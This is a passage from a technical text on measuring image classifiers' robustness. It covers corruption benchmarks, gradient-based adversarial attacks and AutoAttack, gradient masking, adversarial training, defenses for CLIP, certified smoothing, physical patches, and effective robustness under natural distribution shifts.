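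These positions are partly compatible, since Kayyam's claim concerns one type of network and large-scale training now often uses others. Because of the disagreement, testers have reason to measure how much a model relies on each cue instead of inferring it from the model's design or size. Silhouettes, gray versions and texture patches of the same images are easy to make, and a small group of people can check which are still recognizable.

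### When training resembles the test

Developers often add altered images to the training data, a technique called data augmentation. If accuracy on corrupted images then rises, the network may have become less sensitive to image damage in general, or only to the particular damage used in the test.

ImageNet-C makes the second possibility easy to overlook because some of its corruptions are close relatives. Suppose that training with random noise lowers ResNet-50's error by 20 points on each of the three noise types and changes nothing else. The mCE falls by

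(20/88.6 + 20/89.4 + 20/92.3) / 15,

or 4.4 percentage points, from 76.7% to 72.3%. This looks like a general improvement, although the network does no better in fog, snow or blur. The 15 separate results would show the difference at once.

Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier experiments in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for other types. They therefore discourage training on ImageNet-C's corruptions and ask researchers who do so to report it. They supply four extra corruptions for tuning a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and changed color saturation. These are not fully separate from the test corruptions, since speckle noise looks much like shot noise, which is in the test.

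A more demanding check is ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"), which Wang and colleagues describe. Its ten corruptions are the ones least similar in appearance to those of ImageNet-C, and they include sparkles, colored noise patterns and the rippling light seen at the bottom of a pool. If a method helps on ImageNet-C but not on ImageNet-C̄, it probably helps because its augmentations resemble ImageNet-C's corruptions. Li and colleagues mention a 2021 study that reached this conclusion about several popular augmentations.

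The ImageNet-ES team showed the effect in both directions. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 with different additions to the training images and tested each version on clean images, ImageNet-C and their own photographs.

| Training images | Clean images | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8% | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Same, with basic and advanced digital changes | 85.5% | 57.4% | 49.1% |
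| Same as the first row, but half replaced by ImageNet-ES photographs | 86.0% | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| Digital changes and ImageNet-ES photographs | 84.0% | 57.9% | 53.7% |

The advanced digital changes came from AugMix and DeepAugment. Together with the basic ones, they raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 6.4 points but did not improve accuracy on the photographs. Training on photographs raised accuracy on other photographs by 6.2 points and on ImageNet-C by only 0.8. The training and test photographs showed different images but were taken in the same room with the same screen and camera, so part of the 6.2-point gain may be specific to that set-up.

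However, in the same paper, a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with AugMix and DeepAugment averaged 61.4% over the manual settings of ImageNet-ES, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary one. Baek and colleagues list a larger training dataset for this network, which could account for some or all of the 11-point difference. It is also possible that digital changes need full-length training, rather than a short period of fine-tuning, to have a wider effect. The fine-tuning experiment is therefore good evidence that a gain on ImageNet-C need not carry over to photographs, but it doesn't prove that digital changes never help on photographs.

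Training on images that resemble the test images is reasonable when the developer knows the conditions of use. If a factory camera always produces the same kind of sensor noise, it makes sense to train on that noise, and a test with the same noise measures the robustness the factory needs. The result doesn't show how well the classifier would handle fog or a different camera.

To support a wider claim, a developer can leave one family of changes out of the augmentation at a time and test the network on that family. For example, the developer trains one network with noise, weather and digital changes and tests it on blur, then trains another without weather changes and tests it on fog and snow. Repeated training is expensive for a large model, and training images from the web may contain the missing family anyway. In that case, an artificial distortion kept out of training, like those in LAION-C,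 is a more reliable test.

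## Testing against adversarial distortions

An adversarial distortion targets one particular classifier, unlike the distortions in ImageNet-C and LAION-C, so the tester has to search for it. A poor search finds few errors and makes a fragile classifier look robust.

### Accuracy within a budget

Let δ be a change to an image x with correct label y, and let ‖δ‖ be the size of the change. For a perturbation budget ε, the adversarial accuracy of a classifier f is

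A(ε) = average over images of min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) = y},

where 1{…} is 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is the per-image worst case again, so a single harmful change within the budget makes the image count as an error.

The most common measure of a distortion's size is ℓ∞, the largest change to any single input value. Image files store each color value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so testers write limits on ℓ∞ as fractions such as 4/255. The Euclidean size, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A limit on ℓ2 allows large changes to a few values or tiny changes to all of them.

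Scores under a maximum-change budget and a Euclidean budget are not comparable, because each budget includes distortions that the other excludes. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three color channels, or 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255, a common maximum, gives a Euclidean size of 8/255 · √3,072, or 1.74, which is far over the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. Within that Euclidean budget, an attacker could change one value by half the full range, which is far over the 8/255 maximum.

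The definition also provides some checks on published results. Leaving the image unchanged is always within the budget, so adversarial accuracy can't exceed standard accuracy. A larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows, so A(ε) can't rise as ε grows. If each value can change by half the full range, an attacker can turn every image into the same plain gray, so the classifier can do no better than guess. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses this last argument against an earlier report of 70% accuracy at a maximum change of 0.7.

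### Why tiny changes add up

Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each input value x_i by a weight w_i and adds up the results. To lower this score as much as possible, an attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by ε and raises every value that has a negative weight by ε. The score then falls by

ε · Σ |w_i|.

A photograph of 224 × 224 pixels in three colors has 150,528 values. If the mean absolute weight is 0.001, the absolute weights sum to about 150.5. With ε at 4/255, or about 0.0157, the score falls by 0.0157 × 150.5, or about 2.4, although no value changes by more than 1.6% of its range. If the score is the logarithm of the odds that a bird is a waterbird, this lowers a confidence of 90% to 46%.

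Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.001 or −0.001 and each change goes up or down at random, the score typically moves by ε · 0.001 · √150,528, or about 0.006, which is nearly 400 times less than under attack. This helps explain why the ordinary CIFAR-10 network in PRBench kept almost all its correct answers under mild noise and none under attack. Over such short distances, many neural networks are close enough to linear for small changes to add up in the same way.

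### Attacks that follow the gradient

In a network, the gradient of the loss L takes the place of the weights. It shows, for each input value, whether raising it would increase the penalty for a wrong answer, and by how much. The one-step attack, known as the fast gradient sign method, moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

This is the best possible attack on a linear score. In a network, the gradient changes along the way, so one big step can miss errors that several small steps would find. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a smaller step of size α:

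x_(t+1) = Π[x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y))].

The projection Π moves any value outside the budget back to the budget's nearest edge. For example, if a pixel value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2, the value can rise to 108 in four steps and then stays there unless the gradient changes sign. Testers often start from a random point within the budget and may repeat the search from several such points.

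Mądry and colleagues ran these attacks on a single CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist them, with a maximum change of 8/255.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| One step | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |

A tester who stopped after the one-step attack would have overstated this network's accuracy by at least 10 points. Even 45.8% is only an upper limit, because an attack can miss errors.

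The first three attacks are white-box attacks, which require the network's design, all its parameters and the correct labels. The last row shows a transfer attack, in which the tester computes distortions on a substitute model and applies them to the real one. This requires no access to the network under test, but here it barely reduced accuracy. The two 7-step results differ by 36 points, so a report has to state which model the tester used to compute the distortions.

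### The AutoAttack suite

PGD requires the tester to choose a step size and a loss, and a bad choice weakens the attack. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore combined four attacks with fixed settings into a suite called AutoAttack:

- Auto-PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss
- Auto-PGD with a loss based on score differences, aimed in turn at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes
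- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, a random search that makes up to 5,000 queries per image

Square Attack needs only the classifier's score for each class, while the other three attacks need gradients. Auto-PGD starts with a step size of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps increased the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best image so far.

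The second loss solves a problem with very confident networks. Suppose the correct class leads by 10 points in raw score. Cross-entropy then has a small but usable gradient, proportional to about e^−10. If a developer multiplies all the scores by 100, the predicted labels stay exactly the same, but e^−1,000 is too small for the computer to store and the gradient becomes zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference of logits ratio, is

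DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3)),

where z_y is the score of the correct class, and z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves this ratio unchanged.

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components. It gave a lower accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of them, by more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for eight. These are their results for four CIFAR-10 networks at a maximum change of about 8/255.

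| Network | Originally reported | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, score differences | Square Attack | Full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Network A | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Network B | 43.2% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 48.0% | 40.2% |
| Network C | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

One respectable gradient attack barely lowered Network A's accuracy from its standard 93.5%, although the network has no robustness at this budget. Network B's scores seem to be too large. When Croce and Hein divided them by a constant, the gradients reappeared and ordinary PGD gave a much more accurate estimate of robustness. Network C's accuracy is lower under the full suite than under any single attack because different attacks succeeded on different images.

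### Defenses that hide gradients

Networks A, B and C show gradient masking, in which a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without fixing the classifier's errors. Developers can cause it by accident. If a program rounds pixel values before classifying them, a tiny change in the input usually doesn't alter the rounded values, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Larger changes still reach the classifier. Random resizing or added noise has a similar effect, since the gradient from one run may be wrong for the next.

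In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defenses from a single conference and found obfuscated gradients in seven. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. If a defense includes a rounding step, the attacker can run it unchanged but compute the gradient as if the rounding did nothing. If a defense includes a random step, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per attack step in most of their tests of random defenses, and one model's accuracy fell from a reported 52.8% to 26.3%.

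A tester can look for several warning signs:

- Attacks without gradients do better than attacks with them, as for Network C. An attacker who has more information should do at least as well.
- More steps do not help while accuracy is still high. The search may be stuck.
- A one-step attack does more harm than one with many steps.
- Accuracy rises with the budget, exceeds standard accuracy or stays high when the budget is large enough to erase the image.

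The last sign proves that the attack is too weak, since it contradicts the definition, but the others only call for further tests. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss also leveled off after a few steps because the search had found about as much as it could, and many new starting points led to similar values. Square Attack also beat both versions of Auto-PGD on nearly all the handwritten-digit models that Croce and Hein tested. This showed that the gradient attacks were weak, but it didn't show that the defenses were worthless, since several of these models still kept about 90% accuracy under the full suite.

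Some of these checks can run automatically. *Auto-ART* (2026) screens models for masked gradients before scoring them, with a limit of 0.15 on the discrepancy between white-box and black-box results. (Black-box attacks, such as Square Attack, do not use the model's internal values.)

### Adversarial training and its cost

The most dependable defense has been to train on attacked images. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that minimize the average loss. Adversarial training, in Mądry and colleagues' formulation, minimizes the loss after the worst allowed change:

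min over θ of E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y)].

For each batch of training images, the training program runs PGD against the current network and then adjusts the network to classify the attacked images correctly. With seven attack steps, each update takes roughly eight times as much computation as one in standard training.

The attack used in training has to be strong too. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with one-step attacks at a large budget, the networks learned to handle the narrow set of distortions that this attack produces but had no resistance to PGD. Testing with only one-step attacks would not have revealed this failure. Network size also mattered, as some small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class.

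Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. The large CIFAR-10 network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. Suppose an attacker supplies a share q of the images, and the ordinary network gets all of these wrong while the adversarially trained one gets 45.8% right. The adversarially trained network makes fewer errors overall if 45.8q is more than 7.9(1 − q), which means q is above about 15%. For most uses that is a very high rate of attack. However, the calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and a single successful attack on a face-recognition lock may matter more than many ordinary mistakes.

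### The RobustBench leaderboards

RobustBench is a public ranking of defended models that uses AutoAttack as its standard test. Its organizers also invite attacks designed for particular models, so that each entry shows the lowest accuracy anyone has found. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed the 186 models listed in July 2026. The leader in each category was as follows:

| Images and budget | Models listed | Leader's standard accuracy | Leader's adversarial accuracy |
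|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum change 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean size 0.5 | 20 | 95.5% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, maximum change 8/255 | 38 | 75.1% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, maximum change 4/255 | 30 | 78.8% | 62.12% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method. The newest entry on the leaderboards also dates from 2024, so better results may exist elsewhere. Scores on CIFAR-10 have still improved considerably. At the same budget and under the same suite, Mądry and colleagues' network scored 44.0%, and the best network in Croce and Hein's 2020 tests scored 59.5%.

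Papers on defenses seldom report how accurate the same network would be without the defense, so Bunzel compared each model with an ordinary network of the same design. On ImageNet, the defended models' standard accuracy was 8.5 points lower on average. On CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 budget, it was 7.9 points lower for the 41 models with an exact match. The ImageNet gap may be an underestimate, because many of the ordinary networks used an older training recipe. Bunzel also reports a gap of 17.9 points between the average defended ImageNet model and the best ordinary one, but this figure includes unrelated differences in design and training data.

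The choice of attack matters even for well-defended models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists results for four ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images, with perturbations of up to 4/255.

| Model | No attack | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 74.7% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
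| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 79.7% | 63.9% | 62.3% |

PGD alone overstates accuracy by 1.6 to 4.3 points, much less than it did for the models with hidden gradients. Swin-L's 62.3% is slightly above the leaderboard's best score, but the margin of error with 1,000 images is 3 points, so the difference doesn't show that Swin-L is the better model.

Reznik and colleagues then asked whether such models divide images into categories as people do. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two of the four models confidently disagreed, and 60 people chose between the two labels. Each model agreed with people about half the time, but the design guarantees an average of 50%, since exactly one of the two models must match whatever a person chooses. A better comparison comes from 17 other robust models that weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual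 people on 67.3% of the choices, while people agreed with one another on 81.3%. The pictures are deliberately difficult for robust models, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs. Still, it shows that training a classifier to withstand small changes doesn't make its boundaries between categories match people's.

### Vision-language models

CLIP has almost no adversarial robustness of its own. *Robustifying Vision-Language Models via Test-Time Prompt Adaptation* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that adversarial changes of at most 1/255 to pixel values lowered one version's accuracy on ImageNet from 66.7% to 0.6%.

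*Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) sorts the defenses into three families: retraining the model on attacked images, adjusting some of its parameters for each new image, and leaving the model unchanged but altering the image or the list of numbers the model computes from it. Retraining has lowered accuracy on unaltered images. In tests reported in *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025), the most robust of three retrained CLIP models averaged 9.9% accuracy over 13 datasets under attacks at 4/255. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 37.9%, compared with 62.6% for the original model. The three models were retrained on a small dataset, which may explain part of the loss.

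Defenses that act only when a new image arrives score much higher, but testers usually compute the distortions on plain CLIP and then pass the finished images to CLIP with its defense. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) calls this protocol standard and argues that it is realistic, because an attacker can download CLIP but may not know which defense a company has added. That scenario is reasonable to test, but the result is a transfer score, like the 86.0% for Mądry and colleagues' network, and it doesn't show what happens once the attacker learns about the defense.

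Two papers report both kinds of test at 4/255. In the table, the figures for the first two defenses are averages over the same six datasets, and those for the third are averages over ten datasets, including four of the six.

| Defense | Attack on plain CLIP | Attack on CLIP with the defense |
|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 76.7% | 7.2% |
| Test-time counterattack | 16.5% | 1.3% |
| Multi-view counterattack | 45.2% | 17.5% |

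Su and Balogh's method, ATAC, makes five flipped or rotated copies of an image and measures how each change shifts CLIP's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the image. If the shifts point in nearly the same direction, ATAC treats the image as attacked and moves the embedding a long way along that direction. Against the usual attack, this works suspiciously well. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 91.8% under attack but only 79.4% on unaltered images. Accuracy under attack rose to 98.3% when the attacker could change each pixel by up to half the full range, which is enough to turn every image the same gray and hold accuracy to 10%.

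Su and Balogh investigated the first anomaly themselves. An ordinary attack pushes an image directly away from its correct class, so the direction of the push reveals that class and the defense only has to reverse it. When they used attacks whose direction revealed less, ATAC's accuracy dropped and no longer exceeded standard accuracy. Their strongest attack, which accounted for the whole defense, reduced accuracy to 7.2%. They describe this as nontrivial robustness. It is more than the older counterattack retained, but a small fraction of the main reported figure.

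The multi-view counterattack, from *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026), adds its own distortion to two altered copies of the image and averages the results. It kept 17.5% accuracy under an attack designed to defeat it. Two other defenses kept 29.8% and 36.2% under the same attack, but they aren't necessarily stronger, because the attack wasn't designed to defeat them.

Zhu and colleagues' own defense is 55.1% accurate on ImageNet at 1/255, again with distortions computed on plain CLIP. Averaging CLIP's outputs over altered copies of each image gives 54.4%, so the more elaborate parts of the method add little. On eight other datasets, the defended model scored 50.5% under the one-step attack, 52.7% under PGD and 55.4% under AutoAttack. Accuracy usually falls in that order, so the rise is one of the warning signs. Zhu and colleagues also tried an attack that allows for the altered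 copies. Accuracy under it was 53.4%, higher than under ordinary PGD, although an attack that makes good use of extra knowledge shouldn't do worse than one without it.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026) reports stable accuracy across 12 datasets as the perturbation budget grows from 1/255 to 32/255. The defense adjusts its correction to the strength of each attack, which could produce a flat curve when the distortions are designed without accounting for that adjustment. Such a curve is therefore a reason to design a stronger attack.

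### Certified accuracy

Attacks can only set an upper limit on a classifier's accuracy under adversarial distortions. A certificate sets a lower limit by proving that no change within the budget can alter the classifier's answer. For one network that recognizes handwritten digits, Croce and Hein report a proven minimum accuracy of 93.32% and an AutoAttack result of 93.96%, so the true value lies between those figures.

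Randomized smoothing provides such proofs for large networks. The program makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label. Suppose the network labels a share p of all possible noisy copies "waterbird". If an attacker moves the original image by a Euclidean distance r, the noisy copies before and after the move still overlap heavily, and the share can't fall below

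Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The lowest value occurs if the boundary between the labels is a flat surface at right angles to the attacker's move. "Waterbird" keeps its majority as long as r is smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius R is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16. The certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of images that are labeled correctly and have an R at least that large.

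This guarantee is much weaker if the attacker can change every value. Changing each of 150,528 values by ε gives a Euclidean size of ε · √150,528, or about 388ε. To stay within 1.16, ε can be at most 0.003, or about 0.76/255. That is less than the smallest step an ordinary image file can store (1/255), and about a fifth of the change RobustBench allows on ImageNet. The guarantee still covers changes of 1/255 to about 88,000 of the values, or changes of 4/255 to about 5,500 of them.

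The tester must also estimate p from a limited number of copies. If 100 noisy copies all receive the same label, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius rises to about 1.9. Certification therefore takes a lot of computation. Adding more noise gives a larger radius but makes the images harder to recognize. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reports 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, for a model with 67% standard accuracy.

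### Patches, rotations and printed objects

Many researchers doubt that real attackers keep to small budgets. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that few attackers need their changes to be invisible. Someone trying to get a banned picture past a filter can crop it, add a border or try a different picture, and someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign.

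Several experiments support this objection. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown and colleagues, 2017) describes a printed sticker that, when placed beside a banana, caused a classifier to label the banana as a toaster. Such a sticker is easy to see and far outside the usual budgets. If it covers a square of 50 × 50 pixels, or 5% of the image, and changes each value there by half the range, the change has a Euclidean size of 43, compared with a common ImageNet budget of 3. Sharif and colleagues (2016) fooled face-recognition systems with printed eyeglass frames. Eykholt and colleagues (2018) put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a classifier misread it in 84.8% of the video frames taken from a moving car.

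An adversarial physical object has to fool the classifier from many angles and in different light. The attacker therefore maximizes the average loss over random changes of viewpoint and lighting, averaging gradients in the same way that defeats defenses that use randomness. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2018), Athalye and colleagues used this method to design a 3D-printed turtle that a standard ImageNet classifier labeled a rifle in 82% of their test photographs.

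In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2019), Engstrom, Tran and colleagues found that small rotations and shifts caused many errors without any specially designed pixel pattern, and that training against small pixel changes gave little protection. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at an edge white, a change of 255/255, although the picture looks the same. Gradient attacks worked poorly for rotations and shifts, but testers can try a grid of them instead. With 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, the classifier is tested on 31 × 5 × 5 = 775 versions of each image.

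Supporters of small budgets reply that a precise budget makes a robustness claim testable. Croce and Hein could correct 48 published results because each paper had stated how it measured the size of a change and the limit it set. A developer who claims only that a model "resists attackers" can dismiss any successful attack as unrealistic. A classifier also has a fault if it changes its answer when no person can see a difference, whether or not anyone exploits it. Mądry and colleagues chose the maximum change as a first approximation to visual similarity and called for better measures.

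Stating a precise limit on the distortion is justified, but the limit can take forms other than a small change to every pixel. "Any sticker covering up to 5% of the image" and "any rotation up to 30 degrees" are just as precise. Testers can choose a limit based on what an attacker could change. If people upload image files, an attacker controls every pixel, so the usual limits on pixel changes are a sensible minimum. If the images come from a fixed camera that outsiders can't access, an attacker can change only the scene, so tests with stickers and printed objects are more relevant.

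## Separating robustness from accuracy

A classifier may do well on shifted images because it is robust to the shift, or only because it is accurate in general. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two classifiers. Classifier A's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test set to 75% on the shifted one, while classifier B's falls from 90% to 76%. B is slightly more accurate on the shifted images, but its accuracy drops by 14 percentage points, compared with only five for A.

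It is fairer to judge a classifier's robustness by comparing it with others that have the same standard accuracy. Otherwise, a classifier may score higher on the shifted images only because it was more accurate before the shift. The size of the drop in accuracy can also make a bad classifier look robust. A program that picks one of 1,000 classes at random is right 0.1% of the time on both test sets, so its accuracy doesn't drop.

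### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a classifier f as

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are its accuracy on the standard and the shifted test set. The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy to expect from an ordinary classifier with standard accuracy x.

To estimate the baseline, the tester runs many ordinary classifiers on both test sets, plots a point for each and fits a line. Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained only on ImageNet, without any technique meant to make them more robust. Before fitting the line, they converted each accuracy to

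logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

Logit axes stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A rise from 98% to 99% is a change of 0.70 on the logit scale, while a rise from 50% to 51% is a change of only 0.04. Logit axes also prevent a straight line from predicting accuracies above 100%, which can happen on ordinary axes.

Suppose the fitted line is

logit(β) = 0.9 · logit(x) − 0.5.

For classifier A, logit(0.80) is 1.386, so logit(β) is 0.748 and the baseline is 67.9%. A's actual 75% is about 7 points above it. For B, logit(0.90) is 2.197 and the baseline is 81.4%, so B's actual 76% is about 5 points below it. By this measure, A is the more robust classifier.

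The drop in accuracy is a misleading measure of robustness. Three classifiers exactly on the same line, with standard accuracies of 10%, 60% and 95%, would lose 2.3, 13.4 and 5.4 points respectively, although all three have an effective robustness of zero.

Someone choosing between A and B should still take B, which is more accurate on both test sets. Effective robustness is more useful for judging methods, because a method that lifts a classifier above the line might do the same for a more accurate one.

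It isn't enough on its own, however. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a classifier f′ that has had some intervention, such as a new training method, with the same classifier f without it:

τ(f′) = acc₂(f′) − acc₂(f).

Suppose an ordinary classifier has a standard accuracy of 80% and a shifted accuracy of 67.9%. A new training method changes these to 60% and 55%. The baseline shifted accuracy for a standard accuracy of 60% is 46.6%, so effective robustness rises from zero to 8.4 points, but relative robustness is −12.9 points and users are worse off under both conditions. Another method changes the original figures to 90% and 81.4%, which gives a relative robustness of 13.5 points and an effective robustness of zero. That method is well worth using, but its benefit under the shift is expected from its higher standard accuracy. A robustness intervention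 should improve both measures.

### 204 models in 213 conditions

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The models included ordinary ones, ones with robustness interventions, and ones trained on more data than ImageNet. The conditions included seven natural shifts and many synthetic ones, among them 38 kinds of corruption and four adversarial attacks.

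Among ordinary models, a linear fit on standard accuracy explained nearly all the variation in accuracy on ImageNetV2, the repeat of the ImageNet collection (r² = 1.00 after rounding). For ObjectNet, r² was 0.95.

Robustness to synthetic shifts was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Among the models with interventions or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to attacks. The correlations were higher in one test on video frames, at 0.65 for corruptions and 0.84 for attacks, but this doesn't show that training on a synthetic change would help. A model trained on images with altered color saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy under such changes, compared with 12 for an ordinary model. On neighboring video frames, it lost 18 points and the ordinary model lost 19.

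Adversarially trained models looked better in the video tests, which measured standard accuracy on one frame of each video and shifted accuracy on the worst of up to 20 similar frames around it. On one of the two video datasets, adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50 were on average 4.3 points above the baseline, but 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than an ordinary ResNet-50. Their answers changed less from frame to frame, but they made so many errors on the original frames that the ordinary network was still right more often on the worst ones.

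Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small and uneven. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was 2.1 points above the baseline, and some trained on a billion Instagram images were 1.5 points above it. Of two models trained on the same 300 million Google images, one was 1.1 points above the baseline and the other was 0.2 below it. The number of images can't be the whole explanation, because when Taori and colleagues cut ImageNet's training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, accuracy fell but effective robustness stayed the same.

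Two test sets complicate these results. On ImageNet-A, models less accurate than ResNet-50, which had been used to filter the images, scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Because a single straight line can't fit this bend, Taori and colleagues fitted one line on each side of it. On ImageNet-R's paintings and cartoons, some interventions helped. One adversarially trained model was 22.7 points above the baseline and gained 5.7 points of relative robustness, and a model trained on images digitally altered by DeepAugment and AugMix was 11.2 points above the baseline. Hendrycks and colleagues, who made ImageNet-R, had also reported that DeepAugment helped there.

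### Accuracy on the line

These results describe the models of 2020, most of which were trained only on ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined how generally the straight-line relationship holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor classifiers to vision transformers, and compared their accuracy on several pairs of test sets.

| Shift | Models | R² |
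|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.2, a repeat of the collection | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet to ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 with added brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| Wildlife cameras at new locations, pretrained models | 66 | 0.881 |
| The same, models trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

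On CIFAR-10.2, training for longer, changing the settings or using between 1% and 80% of the training images moved a model along the line.

The simple model of image difficulty used earlier to explain ImageNetV2 could also explain such a line. If the same skill determines a classifier's accuracy on both test sets, then Φ⁻¹ of each accuracy is a linear function of that skill, so the two accuracies form a straight line on axes scaled by Φ⁻¹. Miller and colleagues used these axes, which look much like logit axes. Classifiers should depart from the line when a shift requires a skill that the standard test set doesn't measure.

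That may be what happens with tissue images from a new hospital, which uses different stains and imaging methods. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% standard accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% on the new hospital's images. The trend was also irregular for CIFAR-10 images with random noise. In these cases a baseline is of little use, because a model can be far from the line by luck.

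A larger survey, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* (Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues, 2022), found that the line is only one of several patterns. It tested more than 31,000 networks, made by adapting ImageNet models to new tasks, on 172 pairs of standard and shifted datasets. On some pairs, shifted accuracy rose with standard accuracy. On others, networks with nearly the same standard accuracy differed widely under the shift, all networks failed under the shift, or there was no visible trend. Higher standard accuracy was never systematically associated with lower shifted accuracy, so Wenzel and colleagues still recommend choosing the model with the best standard accuracy.

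Other work has found lines that slope downward. In experiments with colored digits and satellite images, *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) found a positive relation when few training labels were wrong and a negative one when many were. On the satellite images, the relation stayed positive if training stopped before the networks had memorized the wrong labels. A tester who plans to use a baseline should therefore first plot the models' accuracy on both test sets. If the shifted images have no labels, a partial check is still possible. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes plotting how often pairs of networks give the same answer on each test set, since this agreement tends to form a line when accuracy does.

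### Shifts that leave the shortcut useful

*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) attributes the rising line to flaws in the test sets. Models that exploit spurious correlations should gain standard accuracy and lose shifted accuracy, so the line could otherwise suggest that these correlations do little harm in practice.

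Suppose that 95% of the birds in a standard test set appear on their usual background. Classifier C uses only the background and is right 95% of the time, while D uses only the bird and is right 75% of the time on any background. On a shifted test set in which 80% of the birds match their background, C scores 80% and D still scores 75%. C is more accurate on both sets, so choosing the classifier with the best shifted accuracy means choosing the one that ignores the bird. D scores higher only if fewer than 75% of the birds match their background.

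Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift can reveal that a model relies on a spurious feature. When these conditions hold, the strong positive relation between standard and shifted accuracy disappears. Most of the leading benchmarks they examined still have that relation, so they consider these benchmarks misspecified for detecting such reliance. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives a medical example. In one set of chest X-rays, patients with a collapsed lung often had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A new test set in which most of these patients also have tubes would reward a classifier for finding the tube, even though it would fail on untreated patients.

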